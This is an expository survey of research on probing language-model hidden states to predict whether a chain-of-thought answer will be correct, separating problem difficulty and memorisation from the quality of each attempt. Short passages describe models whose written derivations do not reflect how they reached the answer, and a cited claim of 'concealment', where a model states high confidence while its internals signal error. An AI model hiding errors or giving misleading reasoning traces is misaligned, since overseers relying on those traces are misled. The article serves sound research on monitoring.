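# Telling Reasoning from Problem Difficulty and Recall in a Language Model's Chain of Thought

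## Three explanations for a signal that predicts the right answer

A language model working on a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it states an answer. As it writes, the model also computes long lists of numbers that readers don't see. A small classifier trained on these numbers can often predict, within the first few words of the reasoning, whether the final answer will be right. Researchers disagree about what the prediction measures. It may reflect how the reasoning is going, how hard the problem is for that model, or whether the problem was in the model's training data.

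David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, ran a simple version of the experiment. Two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, writing one solution per problem. David used a classifier to predict whether a solution would be correct from the model's internal numbers after four tokens of reasoning, which is barely an opening phrase. Given one solution that would end correctly and one that would not, the classifier scored the correct one higher 84% of the time. David concluded that models "internally track their own progress", but the result is also compatible with two other explanations.

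### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It writes one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Inside the model the text passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in models of this size. At every token the model holds a vector of some thousands of numbers, and each layer adds two corrections to it. One correction, from a component called attention, brings in information from other tokens. The other, from a small network called an MLP, transforms what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the update in a form that amounts to:

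new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The hidden state is this vector after a given layer at a given token. Because attention carries information forward, the hidden state at the fourth token of the reasoning can contain much information about the question, such as its topic or how many quantities it mentions. A classifier given only hidden states from the reasoning can therefore base its predictions on features of the problem.

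A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's hidden states. To build one for correctness, a researcher runs the model on many problems, saves the hidden states at a chosen point, and marks each attempt (one chain of thought with its answer) as right or wrong. The researcher then fits the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fitted weight and adds up the results. A high total means the attempt will probably succeed.

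The usual measure of such a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. David's result is an AUROC of 0.84. AUROC depends heavily on which attempts the researcher compares. Pooled AUROC compares attempts from many problems, while within-problem AUROC compares only attempts at the same problem, so difficulty is the same for both attempts in each pair.

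### The attempt, the problem or the item

One possible explanation is that the probe detects how well the attempt is going. A promising opening would leave the model in a different hidden state than a poor one, and the probe would have learned to detect the difference. If so, we could conclude that the hidden state carries information about this particular attempt beyond anything in the question. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing a model that "knows" from the first step whether its reasoning will succeed.

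The signal may instead reflect how easy the problem is for this model. The natural measure of this is the pass rate, the share of the model's attempts at a problem that end in the right answer. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares a probe of this sort to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the exercise is hard. The teacher will often be right without watching the student at all. In that case, the probe would show only that the hidden state contains features of the question, as this model encodes it, that go along with success. That is still useful to know, but the prediction would be the same for every attempt at the question.

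David's figures suggest how much of the probe's score difficulty might explain. Half of the 1,500 problems came from the two easiest levels of MATH and half from the two hardest, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy half and 32.1% of the hard half. At those rates, a predictor based only on which half a problem came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.77. David also tested the probe within each half, where it scored 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, but problems within a half still differ in difficulty. The design can't rule out difficulty as the explanation. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that with one attempt per problem, every comparison is between different problems, so difficulty alone could produce any pooled score. To address this, researchers can sample many attempts per problem or compare the probe with a question-only baseline, a predictor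 given the problem but none of the attempt.

The remaining explanation is that the model saw the question, or a close variant, in training. This often happens with test questions, and researchers call it contamination. A model that has stored the answer will tend to get the question right, and a probe that detects any trace of the earlier encounter will predict success. There is some evidence that such traces exist. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters favoured particular digits of an answer at each layer. The preference tended to form at earlier layers on problems whose text the models could complete word for word than on problems published after the models' release. The two groups of problems came largely from different benchmarks, so familiarity may not account for the whole difference. A probe that detects familiarity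 would be evidence about the model's training history, but it would not show that the model recalled the answer, since a model can carry a trace of a question and still work out the answer afresh.

Difficulty and familiarity also overlap. A problem that a model has memorised is easy for that model and will have a high pass rate. Comparing attempts at the same problem holds both difficulty and familiarity constant. This helps isolate differences between the attempts, but it doesn't show whether the score pooled across problems came from difficulty or from exposure. All three explanations can contribute to the same score.

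### Recall and computation

"Memorised" can mean that a model recalls an answer or that it recalls a method. Asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a model may produce 5,050 because the question and the number occur together in its training data, which is recall of an answer. It may retrieve the rule n(n+1)/2 and put in 100, which is recall of a method. Or it may work from the problem as stated and add the numbers up. The rule would also give the sum to 137, which is 9,453, but the stored answer would not help with that question.

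In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models draw on answers or methods in their training data. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised the probability of what the model wrote. On factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. On simple mathematics (two-step arithmetic, slopes, linear equations), it almost never did, even when the answer was somewhere in the sample. Instead, the influential documents often showed how to carry out the procedure, and a document that mattered for one question tended to matter for others of the same type. For tasks like these, the models appear to have learned a method rather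 than individual answers. This may not hold for competition problems with famous answers.

No sharp line separates the cases, though. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 by removing weight components that matter little on average across its training data, on the theory that these serve narrow purposes such as reciting particular texts. If recall and reasoning were two separate faculties, one would expect tasks to fall into two groups. They fell along a slope:

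| Task | Share of original performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic came out closer to fact recall than to logic, even though most people would call it computation. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorised the sums or calculates them with narrow, specialised machinery.

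Repeated exposure to similar problems also blurs the line between reasoning and recall. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, imagine a model that has seen three school mathematics questions and another that has seen ten thousand. Answering the next question may take real multi-step work for the first model, while the second may only have to complete a familiar pattern. Some researchers therefore use a scale. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), a language model grades mathematics problems from 0, a single application of a standard formula, to 1, a solution that needs a non-obvious construction. The middle of the scale may matter most in practice, because *MemoReason* (2026) reports that outright recall of stored facts is not the dominant memorisation bias in recent models.

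### Why a sensible solution does not settle the matter

Reading the chain of thought is not enough to tell which of these happened, because a model can write a plausible derivation around an answer it already had. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes models that sometimes answered school mathematics problems correctly with no written reasoning at all. They may have computed the answer silently or remembered it, and the right answer would be the same either way. When such a model writes out its steps, a reader cannot assume that the steps produced the answer.

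A model can also give the right answer when its written steps do not support it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained very small models (124 million parameters) on artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. On problems harder than any in training, up to 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation. In more than half of those derivations, the form and arithmetic were correct and the only error was using quantities that the problem did not call for at that step, which a person skimming the text would easily miss. Other models, trained on derivations taken from unrelated problems, never wrote a valid derivation, yet they answered 82% of problems from the training range correctly, mostly the short ones. They must have computed those answers outside the written argument. Models this small, trained on one kind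 of puzzle, may not behave like large ones.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Looking inside the model seems to avoid the trouble with written text, but a successful probe shows only that the hidden states contain information, which the model may not use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this gap to how researchers build probes. They train the probe on frozen hidden states after the model has been trained, so the probe's success need not reflect how the model reaches its own outputs. Barez and colleagues add that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In artificial tests with small networks, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task. So a probe may predict success even if the model has no access to that prediction.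 To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for instance by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model writes and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

A probe may even score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the language model encodes the answer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from a language model's hidden states. They then trained the same probes on a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag. The language model could not encode these tags, so a probe could only memorize them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence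 about the language model. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity. Researchers concluded from this work that a probe's accuracy means little without a stated control.

However, the control has to match the rival explanation. Random labels can detect a probe that memorises its training examples, but not one that reads difficulty, because the hidden state does contain information about difficulty. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the random-label control to chains of thought. It shuffles the true labels among hidden states at the same position in the chain, so that identifying how far along the text is does not count towards a probe's result. For correctness probes, the question-only baseline and the within-problem comparison control for difficulty.

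### What depends on the distinction

Developers and safety researchers increasingly monitor models by checking their written reasoning or hidden states for signs of trouble. A probe that detects only difficulty would flag every hard problem and miss failed attempts at easy ones, which a monitor most needs to catch. Monitors that read the text have a related problem, because in experiments by Puduppully and colleagues, answers and derivations diverged as problems moved beyond the training range, making the text less reliable on unfamiliar problems.

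Money is also at stake, because long chains of thought are expensive. David describes a method that stops the reasoning once the model's distribution over possible answers has narrowed enough, which saves 15–30% of the tokens on a set of school mathematics problems with little loss of accuracy. Bulut notes that systems for serving models already use internal signals of this kind to allocate computing power. A measure of difficulty is good enough for deciding how much computation a question deserves, but not for deciding which of two attempts at that question to abandon. Stopping as soon as a probe can read off an answer is also risky. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) argues that the probe may have picked up a candidate that the model is about to write down but has not settled on.

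The concern about familiarity applies most directly to benchmark scores. In an experiment cited by He and colleagues, researchers added paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to the training data of Llama 2. The model's accuracy on MMLU rose from 45–55% to nearly 89%, close to that of GPT-4, a far stronger model. A simple text search would not have found the paraphrases, because they shared too little wording with the original questions.

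## Predicting success before and during the reasoning

Most correctness probes are built the same way and differ mainly in where the researcher takes the hidden state. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) groups earlier work according to whether that position is the end of the question, a partly written chain of thought, or a finished solution. The position limits what a score can mean. A prediction made at the end of the question is the same for every attempt the model might make, because the model has not yet begun one.

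### Building a correctness probe

A small experiment on computer code, by Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, shows the whole procedure:

1. Sample attempts. Di Cicco ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters, once on each of 444 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench.
2. Label each attempt by its final answer. Code counted as correct if it passed the task's tests. In mathematics, researchers compare the final answer with a reference answer and ignore the steps.
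3. Choose a token position and a layer. Di Cicco took the last token of the prompt and considered the top eight of the model's 36 layers.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the hidden states and labels.
5. Test it on unseen problems. Di Cicco held out a fifth of the tasks and repeated the experiment with 50 different random splits.

The logistic regression in step 4 turns a hidden state h into a probability of success:

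p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting finds the w and b that make the observed labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. Each hidden state in this model has 2,560 numbers and the training set had only about 355 tasks, so an unrestricted probe could match almost any labels, even random ones, while learning very little. Di Cicco therefore compressed the hidden states first, and only the score on unseen tasks counts.

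That score can still be too high. If a researcher samples several attempts at each problem and splits the attempts at random, the same problem appears in both the training and test data, and the probe can succeed by identifying the problem. Di Cicco avoided this by using one attempt per task. Trying every layer and reporting the best test score can also inflate the result. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks.

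A single attempt at a problem shows only whether the model succeeded that time, so estimating a pass rate requires several attempts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used 50 attempts per problem for small models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. Five attempts allow only six possible pass rates, so they rank problems coarsely.

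### Before the first token

A probe can predict success as early as the end of the question, before the model starts to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this on trivia with six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe is simpler than logistic regression. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model got right, subtracted the average for questions it got wrong, and scored each new question by how far its hidden state lay in that direction. On unseen trivia, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83, depending on the model. Without further training, the same direction also predicted which cities a model could place in the right country (AUROC 0.73–0.88).

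On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, the trivia direction scored between 0.50 and 0.60, which is close to guessing. What predicts success on trivia therefore does not carry over to word problems. But probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on each dataset separately did reasonably well on that dataset, so the low score doesn't show that success on word problems is unpredictable.

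For trivia, the signal looks a lot like familiarity. When the researchers asked Mistral 7B for the birth years of notable people, the highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of the lowest-scoring was for Jim Carter, a British actor. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues caution that their probe's measure of correctness is not free of memorisation. An easy factual question is often one whose answer appears many times in the training data, so difficulty and familiarity are hard to separate even in principle.

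Probes do better on mathematics when they are trained directly on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a linear probe for each model on that model's own successes and failures. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC over three mathematics benchmarks was 0.84, again before the model had written anything. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, used small neural networks as probes for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. They balanced each set so that half the attempts were correct and guessing would give 50% accuracy. Their probes' accuracy ranged from 60% to 76.4%.

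All of these researchers also trained a predictor that had no access to the model's hidden states. The table gives some of the results. Percentages are accuracies, and the other numbers are AUROC.

| Study | Model and task | Hidden-state probe | Predictor without hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 0.80 | 0.85 (numerical summary of the question from another model) |
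| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 (same) |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 (weighted word counts) |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 0.91 | 0.86 (same) |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 0.81 | 0.83 (same) |
| Afzal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, olympiad mathematics | 76.4% | 69.1% (BERT, an older language model) |
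| Afzal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice algebra | 60.0% | 53.5% (same) |
| Di Cicco | Qwen3-4B, code | 0.88 | 0.66 (prompt length) |

Probes on the hidden states usually predict success better than predictors that use only the question's text, but the margin depends heavily on the text baseline. On trivia, the text-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, and on code, simple word counts did about as well as the probe or slightly better. So a good part of what these probes predict can be predicted from the question's text. The rest most likely comes from information in the hidden state about how hard the question is for that particular model, which the wording only partly reveals. It can't come from the quality of an attempt, because the model hasn't made one yet.

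Prompt length alone could give a probe a good score. Di Cicco tested for this by fitting a straight line that predicts each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, then subtracting the predictions. A probe trained on what was left still scored 0.84, down from 0.88, so length explains little of the result. But length is a poor measure of difficulty, and Di Cicco did not remove the effect of LiveCodeBench's own grading of tasks as easy, medium or hard.

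Raising a model's reasoning effort made its success harder to predict in advance. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for reasoning effort, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the probe's AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 at the lowest to 0.64 at the highest, while the share of problems solved rose from 87% to 92%. Perhaps a long chain of thought takes directions that the question does not determine. The fall may also be partly noise. The score is an average over three test sets, and one of them, the 2025 edition of the AIME competition, has 30 problems, of which the model missed only two at the highest setting. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, so much of the information was still present, but in a form less accessible to a linear probe.

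### Once the reasoning has begun

David's probe, which reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens, combined the final-layer hidden states of those tokens. Its AUROC stayed around 0.8 until roughly the hundredth token. David also tried to predict success from the length of the text so far and from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. Together they reached 0.59 at token 8, more than 0.21 below the probe. Length could hardly have helped, since nearly every text has the same length at a fixed cut-off. The comparison rules out momentary uncertainty as the explanation for the probe's success, but the question itself could still explain it, because neither measure included any information about the question.

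Afzal and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state after each tenth of the solution to test whether predictions of success improve as the model works. With Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems, probe accuracy was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% after the last. It rose only from 69.1% to 70.9% on problems from Chinese school examinations, but from 60% to 69.4% on multiple-choice algebra.

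Afzal and colleagues suggest that where the probe's accuracy stayed flat, the model had encoded the key information early, possibly including parts of the final calculation. They tested this by stopping Llama partway through its solutions and making it answer immediately. On olympiad problems stopped at 30% of the solution, the forced answer matched the eventual one in only 21 of 100 cases. The probe's accuracy at that point was already 73.8%, close to its final 75.9%, even though the model usually could not yet give its eventual answer. The test is crude, because even at 99% of the solution only 57 of 100 forced answers matched. Still, the flat accuracy is easier to explain if the probe measures something that stays the same throughout a solution, such as the problem's difficulty.

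Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, often reach an answer, re-examine it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states distinguish right from wrong intermediate answers. They ran six open-weight models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks and one of logic puzzles. They split each chain of thought wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new approach, and had another language model extract and grade the answer in each piece. They then trained a probe to predict the grade from the hidden state at the end of the piece.

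For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. The best result, with a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, exceeded 0.9. The probe's probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it rated 80% likely to be right were right. In most settings the average calibration error was 10 percentage points or less. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe gave an answer a high enough probability of being right, the model used up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

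Zhang and colleagues also took hidden states from earlier in each piece, before the model had stated the answer. On MATH, with the same 8-billion-parameter model, prediction accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway, and 5 points lower just before the end. The problem did not change, so the late rise probably comes from the attempt. The simplest explanation is that the answer was taking shape in the text. This does not explain the large share of the accuracy that was there from the start. A single chain of thought can contain both right and wrong answers, but the reported scores mix answers from many problems, so difficulty may still account for much of the accuracy.

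### Errors that the model does not mention

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Yuan and colleagues, offers the boldest interpretation of these signals. It compares a probe with what models say about their own work. They trained the probe on 100 problems from MATH and tested it on 200 others. Using Qwen2.5-3B's hidden state at the end of the full solution, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.95. The usual alternatives scored lower, at 0.82 for agreement among five sampled answers and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence.

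The 0.95 is the best case. On the 200 test problems, the same method reached 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B. Cross-validation on the training problems had given 0.92 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which shows that a score from 100 problems can be too optimistic.

Yuan and colleagues then moved the probe to the end of the first reasoning step, where it scored 0.79 on a set of 89 attempts. The earlier 0.95 came from a different set, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. On the set of 89, the probe scored only 0.80 with the full solution, so it gained almost nothing from the steps after the first. With so few attempts the estimate is imprecise, and the confidence interval for the first-step score runs from 0.63 to 0.84.

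Two further results led Yuan and colleagues to conclude that the model detects errors it does not report. A classifier trained on the words of the first step scored only 0.59, so the wording seemed to carry little information about errors. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave its wrong solutions an average of 4.55 and its right ones 4.87. In 65% of the wrong solutions, the model stated a confidence of at least 4 while the probe put the chance of an error above one half, which Yuan and colleagues call concealment.

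The word implies that the signal is about an error. The text classifier used only the first step, whereas the hidden state at that point also carries information about the question. If the probe detects that the problem is hard, it will beat the text classifier even when the first step contains no mistake. The text classifier was also weak, since it was based on word counts. Kirin studied a different kind of model and found that a language model fine-tuned to judge the visible text predicted success about as well as a probe did when comparing different questions.

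The signal also developed differently between models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the probe's average scores for right and wrong solutions was largest at the first step. In Qwen2.5-7B, it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the course of the solution. One would expect such growth if errors accumulate, while a gap that is widest at the start could easily come from the problem itself. Yuan and colleagues ran a smaller check on attempts at the same problem. They also tried to use the signal to correct the model's answers, without success.

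### Difficulty in the hidden state

For difficulty to explain these scores, a probe must be able to find it in the hidden state, and there is good evidence that it can. The usual way to put a number on difficulty comes from educational testing. Item response theory assigns each problem i a difficulty b and each test-taker j an ability θ, chosen to fit the results of many people on many problems. In its simplest form:

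chance that j solves i = σ(θ_j − b_i)

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict difficulty ratings from the hidden states of 60 open-weight models just after the question. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe orders the problems exactly right and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. The best probe reached 0.88 on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which were rated from school students' results, and 0.81 on programming problems rated from human contests. It reached only 0.58 on GSM8K, where the ratings came from the success of other language models.

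Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models encode what humans find hard better than what language models find hard. The comparison uses different problems for the two kinds of rating, however, so the type of problem could be responsible. In the later study, Lugoloobi and colleagues used the same AMC problems for both, and replaced the success of other models with the model's own pass rate. The difference remained:

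| Predictor | Human difficulty | Model's own pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.83–0.87 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.72–0.74 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Length of the question | 0.15 | 0.19–0.30 |

Part of the gap between the columns may come from noise in pass rates based on a handful of attempts. But the two measures of difficulty do differ, and they differ more as GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer. At every level of effort, the probe's estimate of how hard a problem is for the model predicted failure better than the human rating did. This matters for any attempt to control for difficulty with human labels. David's split of MATH into easy and hard halves uses the benchmark's own difficulty levels, so within each half a probe can still use whatever makes a problem hard for Qwen3-8B in particular.

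Other methods lead to the same conclusion. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), Lee, Yin and colleagues trained a probe on human difficulty ratings and traced the signal to particular attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Disabling heads affected the model's estimate of difficulty, which supports the link. In *The LLM Already Knows* (2025), Zhu, Liu and colleagues estimated difficulty with a value function, which in reinforcement learning gives the expected outcome from each state. If the outcome is a correct answer, this is very nearly the definition of a correctness probe. Researchers therefore use almost the same calculation to measure what some call the model's perception of difficulty and others call its assessment of its own progress.

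In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) studied models that start with a fully masked text and fill it in over many rounds, instead of writing from left to right. In the first round, probes predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80 across four tasks. A probe on an ordinary language model given the same prompts did about as well on most of the tasks, so Chiu and Liu attribute most of this early signal to the difficulty of the prompt. On one task, producing structured data in a set format, they also started five generations for each prompt and let only the one with the best early probe score finish. This did not improve accuracy. On the reasoning and coding tasks, by contrast, the AUROC rose by a further 0.08 to 0.11 during the later rounds.

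### Length and the shape of the path

Difficulty also affects how much a model writes. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that humans find hard, even when it solved those problems reliably, and that longer outputs were less often correct. Any measurement that depends on length can therefore predict correctness without reflecting the quality of the reasoning.

This is a particular danger for studies that treat the hidden states as a path through space, with one point per token, and look for differences in its shape. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured how direct these paths are:

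directness = straight-line distance from first to last hidden state / total length of the path

A value of 1 means the path is straight, and a value near 0 means it wanders. Longer paths tend to score lower because they have more steps in which to wander. Since models write more on hard problems, their paths on those problems will look less direct even if nothing else about the computation has changed.

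Gjølbye and colleagues had six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts attempt 500 problems in each of three fields. On competitive programming, the median correlation between difficulty and directness for the reasoning models was −0.73. To correct for length, the researchers predicted each problem's directness from the logarithm of the solution's length and subtracted the prediction. The correlation then became +0.41, meaning that for a given length, paths on harder problems tended to be more direct. For the ordinary models, the corrected correlation was −0.04. In mathematics, it was +0.05 for reasoning models and −0.11 for ordinary ones. On logic problems that ask whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, it was about +0.25 for both groups.

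The exact size of the effect depends on how one corrects for length, and Gjølbye and colleagues describe it as an association with no established cause. Still, the reversal shows that a researcher who compared the raw paths of correct and incorrect solutions could easily mistake a difference in shape caused by length for a sign of good reasoning.

### A sample that gets harder

David points out that length also affects which solutions a researcher can study at each position. A probe at token 256 can use only solutions at least that long. Short solutions to easy problems have already ended, so the sample shrinks and harder problems make up more of it. Of David's 1,500 solutions, 566 were unfinished at the 512-token limit. Past token 256, most of the remaining solutions were wrong.

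David gives this as the reason the probe's pooled score declines at later positions. The hidden states need not have lost any information, because the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant within the easy and hard halves. By a rough calculation, a predictor given only the half a problem came from would score about 0.77 on the full sample. If easy problems fell to a tenth of the sample and the solving rates stayed the same, its score would drop to 0.60, even though the predictor would have the same information about each problem.

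The same reasoning applies to the high score at token 4, where the problems in the sample vary most in difficulty and a probe can therefore gain the most from detecting it. David acknowledges that the hidden state reflects how easy the question is as well as the model's confidence. Bulut observes that most positive results in this literature were obtained without controlling for difficulty, and Kirin found that leaving difficulty out of the comparison roughly tripled the apparent contribution of the hidden states. It remains open whether a probe that scores 0.8 or 0.9 across many problems could also distinguish an attempt that will succeed from one that will fail on the same problem.

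## Telling the problem from the attempt

A pooled AUROC combines two abilities: ranking problems by how likely the model is to solve them, and ranking attempts at the same problem. Bulut separates the two with a short calculation and applies it to published data. In most experiments of this kind, comparisons between attempts at the same problem have almost no weight in the pooled score.

### Two kinds of pair

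An AUROC is an average over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt. A pair counts 1 if the probe orders it correctly, ½ if the scores are tied, and 0 otherwise. In some pairs both attempts are at the same problem, and in the rest they are at different problems. One can average each group separately and then weight the two averages by the size of the groups:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

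Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. If the model succeeds in Cᵢ attempts at problem i and fails in Fᵢ, that problem supplies Cᵢ × Fᵢ of these pairs, so

λ = Σ(Cᵢ × Fᵢ) / (ΣCᵢ × ΣFᵢ)

A question-only score is the same for every attempt at a problem. Any two attempts at the same problem therefore tie, and the within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well the score predicts success overall. A within-problem AUROC above 0.5 has to come from something that varies between attempts.

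Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 9 of 10 attempts and a hard one in 1 of 10. A score that depends only on which problem it is gives all the easy attempts 1 and all the hard attempts 0. There are 10 correct and 10 incorrect attempts, and so 100 pairs:

| Correct attempt | Incorrect attempt | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
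| Easy problem | Hard problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right order |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong order |

The score orders 81 of the 82 between-problem pairs correctly and ties on the 18 within-problem pairs. So λ is 0.18, and the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.90. The AUROC is this high even though the probe can't tell a good attempt from a bad one on the same problem.

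Real tasks can behave like this. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps using software tools. They found that one agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another task from the same project in one of ten, and they calculated the same 0.90.

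With only two problems, 18% of the pairs come from the same problem, but this share drops quickly as problems are added. With 50 easy and 50 hard problems at the same pass rates, 900 of the 250,000 pairs are same-problem pairs, so λ is 0.0036. The score that separates easy from hard problems still reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.90. If it also ordered every same-problem pair correctly, and nothing else changed, the pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.902.

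In one dataset that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, same-task pairs made up 0.07% of all pairs. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report an average of just under 1% for five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They studied a model's certainty about its next token, averaged over the whole response. One version of this measure scored 0.80 on pairs from different questions and 0.58 on pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was also 0.80, so the weaker same-question result was not visible in it.

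David used the usual design of one attempt per problem, which gives no same-problem pairs, so λ is 0. A probe tested this way may still have detected something about the attempt, because recognising failing attempts would also improve its score on pairs from different problems. But recognising hard problems would improve that score too, so we can't tell from the pooled score which of the two the probe recognises.

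Pooled scores can rank predictors in the wrong order. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared probes on an agent's hidden states with a baseline of three numbers describing how long the run had been so far. The baseline's pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the probes' at all four checkpoints, but within a task it was 0.50, which is chance.

Pooling attempts by different models causes similar trouble, because a score can then do well by reflecting which model is stronger. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), predictions that gave every task the same difficulty, and so differed only by model, still reached an AUROC of 0.715. "Same problem" in the formula should therefore also mean the same model. Datasets that combine several sources have the same issue, which is why *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026)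 leaves pooled AUROC out of its headline results.

### How far difficulty alone can go

The best possible question-only score is the model's true pass rate on each problem. We can't know this rate exactly, but we can estimate it from repeated attempts. Bulut scored each attempt by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. This score doesn't use the text of the question or the attempt.

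The score reached an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,315 public math solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The estimate was very crude, because 92% of the 91,573 problems had only one other attempt, and for those the score recorded only whether that attempt had succeeded. On GPQA-diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Bulut had 256 attempts by Llama-3.3-70B at each of 64 questions, and the AUROC was 0.917. Published probes of internal states reach between 0.79 and 0.95, by Bulut's count. The score does about as well as many of them without using any information about the attempt, though the comparison is loose because the probes used other models and other problems.

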